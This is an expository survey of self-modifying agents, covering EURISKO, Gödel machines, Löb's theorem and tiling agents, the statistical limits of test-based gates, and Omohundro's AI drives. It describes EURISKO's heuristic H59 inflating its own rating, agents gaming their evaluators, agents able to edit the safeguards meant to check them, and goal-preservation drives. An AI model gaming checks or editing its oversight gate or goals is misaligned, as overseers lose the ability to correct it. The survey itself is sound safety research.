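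Improving heuristics took more work than improving other concepts. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing another concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic is any good. In one case, EURISKO tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version passed its preliminary relevance check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, then tracked their results and kept two.

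The ratings also failed. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group did not understand why until they watched it run. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for other heuristics' work without contributing anything.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Another heuristic directed EURISKO to delete every heuristic the program had created, and was one of the first deleted. EURISKO could also modify the code that controlled its overall operation, but this always led to bugs.

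Lenat won the game's national tournament with EURISKO's fleets in 1981 and 1982. The program had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the designs, but Lenat had reviewed its work about every 12 hours, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. The victories therefore don't show how well the ratings would have guided the program on its own.

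### Using idle time

The cost $C$ also depends on when the agent does the work. A robot delays the parcels if it plans while its van is waiting, but uses little more than electricity if it plans while charging overnight. In his 1990 dissertation, Horvitz considered storing parts of a probability calculation during idle time. He later developed the idea into continual computation, in which a system uses idle time to prepare for problems it is likely to face next. Lin and colleagues cite this work as metareasoning about streams of problems instead of single ones.

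Suppose a robot's round tomorrow will be in the town centre with probability 0.6, at the harbour with probability 0.3 or in the hills with probability 0.1. Planning any of these rounds takes 6 minutes, and the robot has 10 idle minutes tonight. If each minute of preparation saves a minute when that round comes up, a minute spent on the town centre saves 0.6 minutes on average and a minute spent on the harbour saves 0.3. The robot should finish planning the town centre first and give the remaining 4 minutes to the harbour. This saves 4.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.3 if it divides the time equally among the three rounds. If delay matters more on some rounds than on others, the robot should weight each round's probability by how much delay matters on it.

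When idle time has several good uses, choosing one means giving up another. At even odds of success, the planner rewrite saves an expected 1,000 seconds for 1,800 seconds of work, or about 0.56 seconds per second of work. Preparing for the town centre saves slightly more per second, and preparing for the harbour saves much less. The robot should therefore prepare for the town centre each night and spend the other 4 minutes on the rewrite. The rewrite takes seven or eight nights, during which the robot gives up 540 seconds of expected savings at the harbour for an expected 1,000 from the new planner.

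### What is hard to estimate

All these calculations need an estimate of how often the procedure will be used, and past use can be a poor guide to that. After EURISKO's first win, the tournament's organisers changed the rules, which made many of its best designs illegal or useless. But most of its general heuristics about the game remained valid. One of them, to choose values near an extreme but not at it, helped it design a new fleet quickly. A broad improvement may save less per use than a specialised one but stay useful for longer.

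Interactions between changes are difficult to account for because the number of combinations grows fast. Twenty possible changes can be combined in more than a million ways. COMPOSER avoids searching these combinations by adding one rule at a time, but it can miss pairs of rules that help the planner only when used together.

The effect on later improvements may be the hardest to predict. When Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976, he planned to find new heuristics with the methods his earlier program, AM, had used to find mathematical concepts. The results were terrible, because each heuristic consisted of large blocks of code and most alterations broke them. Over six years, the group divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts, and the average length of a part fell from 60 lines to 3. The same methods of altering and combining code then began to produce useful heuristics. Lenat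 concluded that a suitable representation of knowledge was even more necessary than new heuristics, but his group had not considered changing the representation until 1979.

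## Self-rewriting backed by proof

A heuristic can inflate its own rating, as EURISKO's H59 did, but a mathematical proof is much harder to fake. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

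### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites that are provably worth making. The machine has a lifetime of $T$ steps, and its utility at step $t$ is the total reward it expects from then on:

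$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The searcher's proofs start from axioms. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Others give the resources each instruction uses, the rewards for particular events and the ways the environment might respond to the machine's actions. The rest cover arithmetic, probability, the utility function and the machine's initial code. The machine can store a complete description of its own code because a program can print its own text. For the delivery robot, the axioms might include the time its processor takes to add two numbers, the reward for a delivered parcel and the 0.7 probability that the swing bridge is open.

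The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what part of the machine's memory now contains. This keeps invalid steps out. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. The machine runs it only if the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which has the form

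$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{carry on at } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time.

Carrying on includes searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side covers everything the searcher might find later and the time it would spend looking. Suppose the robot has 1,000 routes left to plan and has found a rewrite that saves 2 seconds per route and takes 300 seconds to install. Further search would find one that saves 3 seconds per route and takes just as long to install, but only after another 400 routes. Waiting for it would save 600 × 3 − 300 = 1,500 seconds. Switching now would save at least 1,000 × 2 − 300 = 1,700 seconds, so the robot should switch.

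If the robot were to find the better rewrite after only 100 routes, waiting would be worth 2,400 seconds. Switching both now and later would be worth 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 − 600 = 2,300 seconds, so the robot should wait. In practice, the robot doesn't know what the search will find, so its proof has to cover every possibility the axioms allow.

The design also deals with the regress of reasoning about reasoning. The designer chooses how the solver and the searcher initially split computing time, without having to prove that the choice is good. The machine can change the split later if it proves that the change would be worthwhile.

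### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine adopts is "globally optimal", meaning that running it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short because this comparison is already part of the target theorem. Utility covers the machine's remaining lifetime, so it includes a rewrite's effect on later rewrites, which was the term $B$ in the investment comparison.

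The theorem compares the rewrite only with what the present program would go on to do, and a poor program is easy to improve on. It therefore doesn't show that the new program is the best one for the machine, which Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality requires. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

The theorem also depends on the axioms. An inconsistent set of axioms can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful, and even consistent axioms can be false. If the robot's axioms overstate its battery's range, it may correctly derive that it should delete the code that checks the charge, and then run out of power.

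Observations can make a false axiom more dangerous. Suppose the robot has an axiom that the bridge never opens to ships before noon. If it then records the bridge opening at ten, its proof system contains a contradiction and can prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. An early opening does not contradict an axiom that gives it a probability of 1%, though the robot may still have the probability wrong.

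### Useful changes without a usable proof

Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine may therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, even with unlimited time. By Rice's theorem, a related result, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Schmidhuber replies that these limits matter little to a machine with a finite life, because it has to deal with only a limited number of events.

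Some proofs are easy. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns rewards by pressing a lever, but its initial solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. The machine also doesn't have to calculate exact utilities. It may be able to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

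Other proofs may exist but take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time equal to its probability, and restarts the techniques with increasingly long runs, much like the doubling schedule for contract algorithms. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the right technique is 12 instructions long, its probability is $10^{-12}$. A technique that could write the proof in one second on its own would then take about $10^{12}$ seconds, or more than 30,000 years. This search is still optimal in the sense that it slows the technique by a constant factor, which does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. A designer can start with a better searcher, since the optimality theorem holds for any searcher.

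Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt changes they can't prove useful, and COMPOSER did the same based on sample problems. A Gödel machine could also reason about such samples, but it would need axioms linking them to future problems.

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine. Some recent programs named after it accept changes based on test scores instead of proofs.

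### Löb's theorem

Even if its axioms are correct and its proof search is fast, a proof-based agent has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Let $T$ be a system of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes that if $T$ proves a statement, the statement is true. Löb's theorem limits how much of this belief $T$ can prove:

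$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

In other words, $T$ can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only about statements it can prove anyway.

The argument uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, because checking a finished proof is mechanical, and from these two facts it can prove $\varphi$. This reasoning can be carried out inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, the two combine to give $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, and therefore $\varphi$.

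If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the statement $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Two generations of a robot

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, applied Löb's theorem to agents that build their own successors. An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor much like itself, which will approve another, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

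Suppose a robot, R1, takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe, meaning that the van won't run out of charge on the road. R1 has designed a successor, R2, which plans much faster but follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. Switching R2 on is itself an action, so R1 needs a proof in $T$ that switching it on is safe.

R1 can't simply work out everything R2 will do. If it could, R2 would be no better at planning than R1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict an agent smarter than oneself. R1 has to reason about R2 in general terms:

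1. R2 takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. R1 can establish this by reading R2's code.
2. If $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever R2 does is safe.

The second step fails because, by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove it for a particular action only if $T$ can already prove that the action is safe. To prove it for every action R2 might consider, $T$ would have to prove that all of them are safe, including driving into the hills on an empty battery. R1 has no reason to think that R2 will drive there, but it can't rule out that R2 will find a proof that the drive is safe, because ruling this out would require proving $T$ consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

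The same difficulty arises for agents that maximise expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent adopts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor of the same design by the direct argument, the agent would have to prove that the successor's default is its worst possible action.

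Their design essentially becomes a Gödel machine if the default is to keep making choices by proof. This would make it very hard for the machine to prove its target theorem. In simple cases, such as the lever, the machine may work out the consequences directly, but to prove something about later rewrites that it can't foresee, it would have to trust its own future proofs.

### Too much trust leads to endless delay

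Another possible remedy is to let the agent assume that its successors' proofs are correct. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that any agent that acts on its own proofs already believes this, even though it can't prove it. The agent should therefore accept a proof in the same system from any source. This works for a proof the agent already has, but R1 has to approve R2 before R2 writes any proofs. If R1 can use the belief as an axiom in that decision, Löb's theorem applies again.

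Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong even without formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

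An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button, because it can't prove that waiting is acceptable. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects it from the paradox but also prevents it from approving good successors. A solution must let the agent trust its successors without letting each one leave the work to the next.

### Weaker theories and unspecified numbers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest answer gives each generation a slightly weaker proof system than the last. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ consist of $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. If R1 uses $T_1$ and R2 uses $T_0$, the second step of R1's argument is now an axiom, so R1 can approve R2. But R2 can't use the same argument to approve a successor that also uses $T_0$. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can rewrite itself in this way only seven times.

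The sequence does not have to run out. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite series of theories in which each theory $T_n$ proves that certain theorems of the next are true:

$$T_n \text{ proves } \Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi.$$

This holds only when $\varphi$ has the form "for every time $\ell$, a given condition, which a computer can check, holds up to $\ell$". "The van never runs out of charge" has this form, but "someone will press the button eventually" does not. Fallenstein and Soares also showed how to state a comparison of total discounted rewards in the required form if the rewards and discounts are computable. An agent using these theories could then justify any number of rewrites.

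A third answer, parametric polymorphism, lets both generations use the same theory. It contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number whose value it leaves open, and an axiom of the form

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

Suppose R1's goal is for the van to be safe for the next $\kappa$ steps. R2 takes over one step later, so it must keep the van safe for only $\kappa - 1$ more. R2 acts only on proofs of safety for $\kappa$ steps, and the axiom converts these into the guarantee for $\kappa - 1$ steps that R1 needs. R2 can approve R3 in the same way, because $\kappa$ has no definite value that could reach zero. The drawback is that each generation trusts the next only for goals it can state in terms of $\kappa$ steps.

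*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, compares these proposals, using the name "waterfall" for infinite sequences of theories.

| Proposal | Can approve successors indefinitely | Avoids endless delay | Can leave its code unchanged | Can copy an identical agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello's waterfall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | No | No |
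| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The waterfall agents can't trust an exact copy of themselves, so they have to change their code at every step, even when they have nothing to improve. In the last column, an agent sees its double solve a hard problem and would like to save time by copying what it did, but none of the three can. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent trust a copy's future decisions but not the decision it faces now.

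Most of these agents can't trust their own notes. Suppose a robot that is short of memory proves a theorem and writes only the theorem in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it must have proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again.

### Replacing proof with probability

In a 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares gave the name Vingean reflection to the problem of reasoning reliably about successors whose actions one can't predict. They argued that standard expected utility theory doesn't capture this problem, because the theory's ideal agent would calculate in advance everything its successor would do. They used proofs because proofs were the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

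Probabilities might allow an agent to trust itself without contradiction. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it can't determine them exactly. If the probability $P(\varphi)$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, however narrow the range. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an agent based on this system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form, and no real computer could run the system.

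Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a system eventually treats its later probabilities as reliable. Given only that it will later assign a statement a probability above 0.7, it assigns that statement a probability of at least about 0.7 now.

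This avoids Löb's theorem because the trust is approximate and develops only in the long run. The system's early probabilities can be almost anything, and there is no practical limit on how long they take to become good. The result is also about beliefs, but R1 has to decide whether to switch R2 on.

### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Whether an agent trusts its later versions depends partly on how it makes decisions.

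Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks an agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed on heads, an ordinary expected-utility agent refuses to pay. But before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, so an ordinary agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) pays without needing a rewrite, because it takes the action it would have committed to before it knew how the coin would land.

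One version of UDT chooses a complete plan for every situation at the start. Demski and colleagues easily prove that it has no reason to modify itself, but this agent never has to trust a later decision. A more realistic version chooses each response when it is needed, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that its other choice is red, it will choose red too, and would do better to rewrite itself.

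Demski and colleagues proved that the more realistic version never strictly prefers to modify itself, under assumptions that rule out this kind of failure. They assume only that the agent knows the rule it will use to make later choices, not what those choices will be. But they also assume that it knows how good those choices will be, or overestimates them. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before knowing the move. They also limit each self-modification to changing the agent's response to one situation.

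They also assume that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Their model therefore ignores the computation an agent uses, and gives no value to a rewrite that makes the same choices with less of it. Their theorem covers whether an agent would keep its way of making decisions, but doesn't address whether it should build a faster planner.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* extends this work to agents that have to learn how good their choices are. If an agent's error in judging its later choices is at most $\varepsilon$, and the other assumptions hold, the apparent advantage of modifying itself is also at most $\varepsilon$. The paper then gives conditions under which the average error approaches zero over time. This can happen even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that errs on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will have made 100 mistakes after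 10,000 rounds, an error rate of 1% that keeps falling. Occasional mistakes may be acceptable when choosing routes, but a single bad rewrite could permanently damage the agent. Demski and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Whether agents need proofs

Engineers usually test a new program rather than prove that it is better than the old one, and a robot could likewise adopt a new planner because it did well on a thousand sample routes. On this view, the Löbian obstacle is a problem only for an unrealistic kind of agent. In their 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

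The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives two reasons to study proof-based agents anyway. First, people already use formal methods when software must be extremely reliable, as in autopilots, and an agent might do the same for its most dangerous self-modifications. Second, many of the difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. The second reason is only partly convincing. The procrastination paradox did reappear in Christiano's system, but Demski and colleagues cite an observation by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem itself does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

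A better argument for requiring very high confidence is that errors accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 rewrites are all safe is only 37%. This matters most if the agent makes many changes and nobody can undo them. If people review each change and can restore the old version, a lower standard may be enough.

An agent could also avoid the problem by leaving part of itself fixed. It then doesn't have to approve changes to its acceptance gate, but it also can't improve that gate. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with the tiling work, suggests studying systems whose learning algorithm has a fixed metalevel but whose object-level abilities can still become very powerful. Lenat protected part of EURISKO in a similar way.

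An agent can also use proofs and tests for different purposes. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving agents to use formal logic when they need to be very sure of a specific property of a successor's code. The robot might prove that its new planner never chooses a route longer than a set distance. It could then use road tests to find out how far the van can go on one charge and whether the new routes are any faster.

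## What tests can and cannot certify about a self-change

Most agents that rewrite themselves rely on tests instead of proofs to decide whether to accept a change. The test may be a set of tasks, an automated reviewer or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good a result is. Such tests cover a limited number of cases for a limited time, but the value of a change depends on everything the agent does afterwards.

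### Why no automatic gate can always be right

A gate can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a change that is not an improvement, or rejecting one that is. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic gate can avoid both for all programs. In their model, the gate $V$ receives the current program $p$ and a candidate $q$, and must always halt with 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). $J(p)$ is the program's true score, which may be impossible to compute. A perfect gate would satisfy

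$$V(p,q) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad J(q) > J(p).$$

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. For any gate $V$, there is a candidate $q$ that works as follows:

1. It runs $V$ on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$.
2. If $V$ accepts, $q$ outputs 0.
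3. If $V$ rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no better than $p$. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. A planner could make the robot's gate wrong in the same way by running a copy of the gate and planning long routes if the copy accepts the planner and short ones if it rejects the planner.

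The candidate has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do this. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, since "better than $p$" is a property of a program's behaviour once $p$ is fixed. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate, and they use the same construction to show that an easier task is also impossible.

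In that task, the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any, and it can read the code of the program that generates the list. But the generator can make the first candidate a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of $p$. If the gate picks the first candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate picks a copy of $p$ or nothing, the first candidate outputs 1, and the gate has missed a real improvement.

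Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. Another program could work through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that is at least a half. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

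Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an agent to build the bad candidate deliberately, but the candidate still exists. The agent may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

A gate can avoid one kind of mistake by accepting everything or rejecting everything. A gate that requires a proof, like a Gödel machine's, never accepts a non-improvement if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

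### What a limited test can guarantee

The guarantees hold again if the gate measures something it can always finish measuring. Suppose a program's score counts only what it does within $T$ steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than the current program. It always halts, picks only proposals that raise this limited score, and finds one if any of the proposals do.

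The self-referential candidate no longer works because the gate's full check takes more than $T$ steps. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee applies only to the limited score, however, and a series of updates can raise that score while making the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct an agent that solves every task, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes it fast on one task and breaks it on another. With ten tasks, the results are:

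| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that measures the test score perfectly accepts all of these updates, even though nothing in the example tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here.

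A test can also include too few inputs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example based on the last three binary digits of a number. The correct rule outputs 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and 0 otherwise, but the agent has learned to copy the third digit from the right. On the inputs 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), both rules give 0, 1 and 1, so the agent passes all three tests. On the input 1 (001), the agent answers 0 when the correct answer is 1.

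If the gate had tested 1 instead of 6, three tests would have certified the answer for every number. This would work because the designer knows in advance that the rule adds up some of those three digits and checks whether the total is odd. Lu proved that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs.

### Choosing the luckiest change

Even when the test tasks are representative, choosing the best-scoring change favours lucky ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and proposes 20 changes that make no difference. If the gate scores each change on 100 tasks, and the results are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

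$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the useless changes will therefore score about 59%, an apparent gain of 9 points.

Testing the winner on 100 new tasks removes this bias. Its expected score is 50%, because the new tasks played no part in choosing it, but it still has a 46% chance of scoring higher by luck. If a change must score at least 59% on the new tasks to pass, a useless change has only a 4% chance of passing, but a change that raises the success rate to 53% passes only about one time in seven. A larger test reduces both problems. With 10,000 tasks per change, the best of the 20 useless changes appears only 0.9 points better.

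In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much test scores overstated accuracy when small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the program reused the same 16 test tasks in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate tasks. With 256 test tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

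Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Scores on these tasks stay unbiased only if nobody uses them to choose the next change.

### Limiting mistakes over many rounds

Errors accumulate over many rewrites, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides a fixed error allowance among the rounds to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If the allowance is 5% and each round uses half of what remains, the first round gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.005%. For an agent with a known success rate of 50%, a change tested on 100 new tasks would need to score at least 61% in the first round and 70% in the tenth. The rising threshold makes each test safer, but it also excludes more real improvements.

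*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe from measured features may have to reject nearly all safe changes to keep out unsafe ones. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must sum to at most 1 over a million rounds, it can accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes. A gate that requires proof of safety does not face this limit, but it rejects any safe change it cannot prove safe.

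*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets the less demanding goal of limiting the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause more than a tolerated loss. The gate can therefore become less strict after it has accepted several changes. The method also adjusts for reused test tasks, and its guarantee assumes that this adjustment is large enough.

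The experiments used agents that revised the scaffold around a language model, with two models and three sets of question-answering and programming tasks. When the gate accepted any change with a higher score, 45.59% of accepted changes were actually worse. The method reduced this to 2.78% and achieved the highest average final gain, 24.84 points.

Hu and Tang, however, found that none of the stricter rules they tested led to better final performance over whole runs than simply accepting the version with the highest score. This may be because a version chosen partly by luck has an inflated score, which later changes must beat even under the simple rule. The two studies also used different models and let them change different things, so it isn't clear how far either result applies to other agents.

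### When changes outgrow the data

Self-modification can also make test results a less reliable guide to future performance by expanding what the agent could learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that learn predictors, which are rules that assign a label to each input. The agent's reachable family contains every predictor available to it after any series of changes that its own decision rule would accept.

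The VC dimension of a family of rules measures its capacity as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Rules like "the drive will be late if it starts after time $t$" have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can give one departure either label, but it can't label an earlier departure late and a later one on time. If a family can fit every possible labelling of 500 examples, a perfect fit to them is no evidence of how well it will predict the next one.

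For a family with VC dimension $K$ and $m$ independent examples, the measured and true error of every predictor in the family differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent has a learning guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data if and only if the capacity of its whole reachable family is bounded. In one of their examples, an agent fits curves and can switch to a more flexible type of curve whenever its utility rises. Each switch may look like an improvement, but without a cap the reachable family can grow until no amount of data is enough for the guarantee.

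Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. An agent that holds one fixed predictor at a time has zero capacity at every moment, but if its rewrites can reach any predictor, the family of reachable predictors has unlimited capacity.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose two gates. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family whose capacity is capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount $\tau$. An agent that starts with a true error of 0.30 can accept at most ten changes if $\tau$ is 0.02 and the best predictor in the capped family has an error of 0.10.

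This theorem also concerns worst cases, and Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks often generalise much better than such bounds predict. The proofs assume that the data come independently from one fixed distribution, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect the data it collects.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) provides limited experimental evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin trained a small classifier on artificial data and either stopped at a fixed limit or kept going. Accuracy hardly changed, at 91.7% with the limit and 91.5% without it. The gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the reported uncertainties were large, at 0.034 and 0.037. The classifier didn't rewrite itself, and the family of predictors stayed the same, so the experiment shows a possible effect of longer training but doesn't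 test the theorem about growing capacity.

### What this means for ordinary updates

The candidate in Moser and colleagues' proof runs a copy of the gate and then does the opposite of the gate's prediction. An ordinary update, such as a patch that speeds up the robot's driving-time estimates, does not do this. Moser and colleagues describe their impossibility theorems as worst-case results, which do not imply that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates can't exist for restricted settings.

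The objection is weaker against the other results. The agent can drift without any self-reference, and the luckiest change gets selected even when nothing tries to fool the gate. In later experiments, some agents did game their evaluators. The impossibility theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but only measurement can show how often a particular gate makes mistakes.

One way to check a gate is to remove the property it should measure and see whether its scores change. If they don't, the gate is not measuring that property. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a check of this kind that took 40 calls to a language model. The paper also recommends checking the settings a gate relies on. In one case, a company's gateway had dropped the required output format from requests without reporting an error.

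Such a check certifies only the gate that the engineers tested. Wang and colleagues argue that the gate therefore needs protection from the agent's own edits, for example by being placed in a separate approval system. Part of EURISKO also needed protection from the program's own edits.

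## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

An agent that can edit its own acceptance gate can probably edit its own goals as well. Omohundro's influential argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. Later researchers turned parts of this argument into theorems and found cases where it fails.

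### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's argument assumes a system that has a goal, can roughly predict what its actions will lead to, and takes the actions most likely to achieve the goal. Some of those actions change the system's own software or hardware, and it judges the results by the goal it has now. The argument applies to any goal and any technology. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

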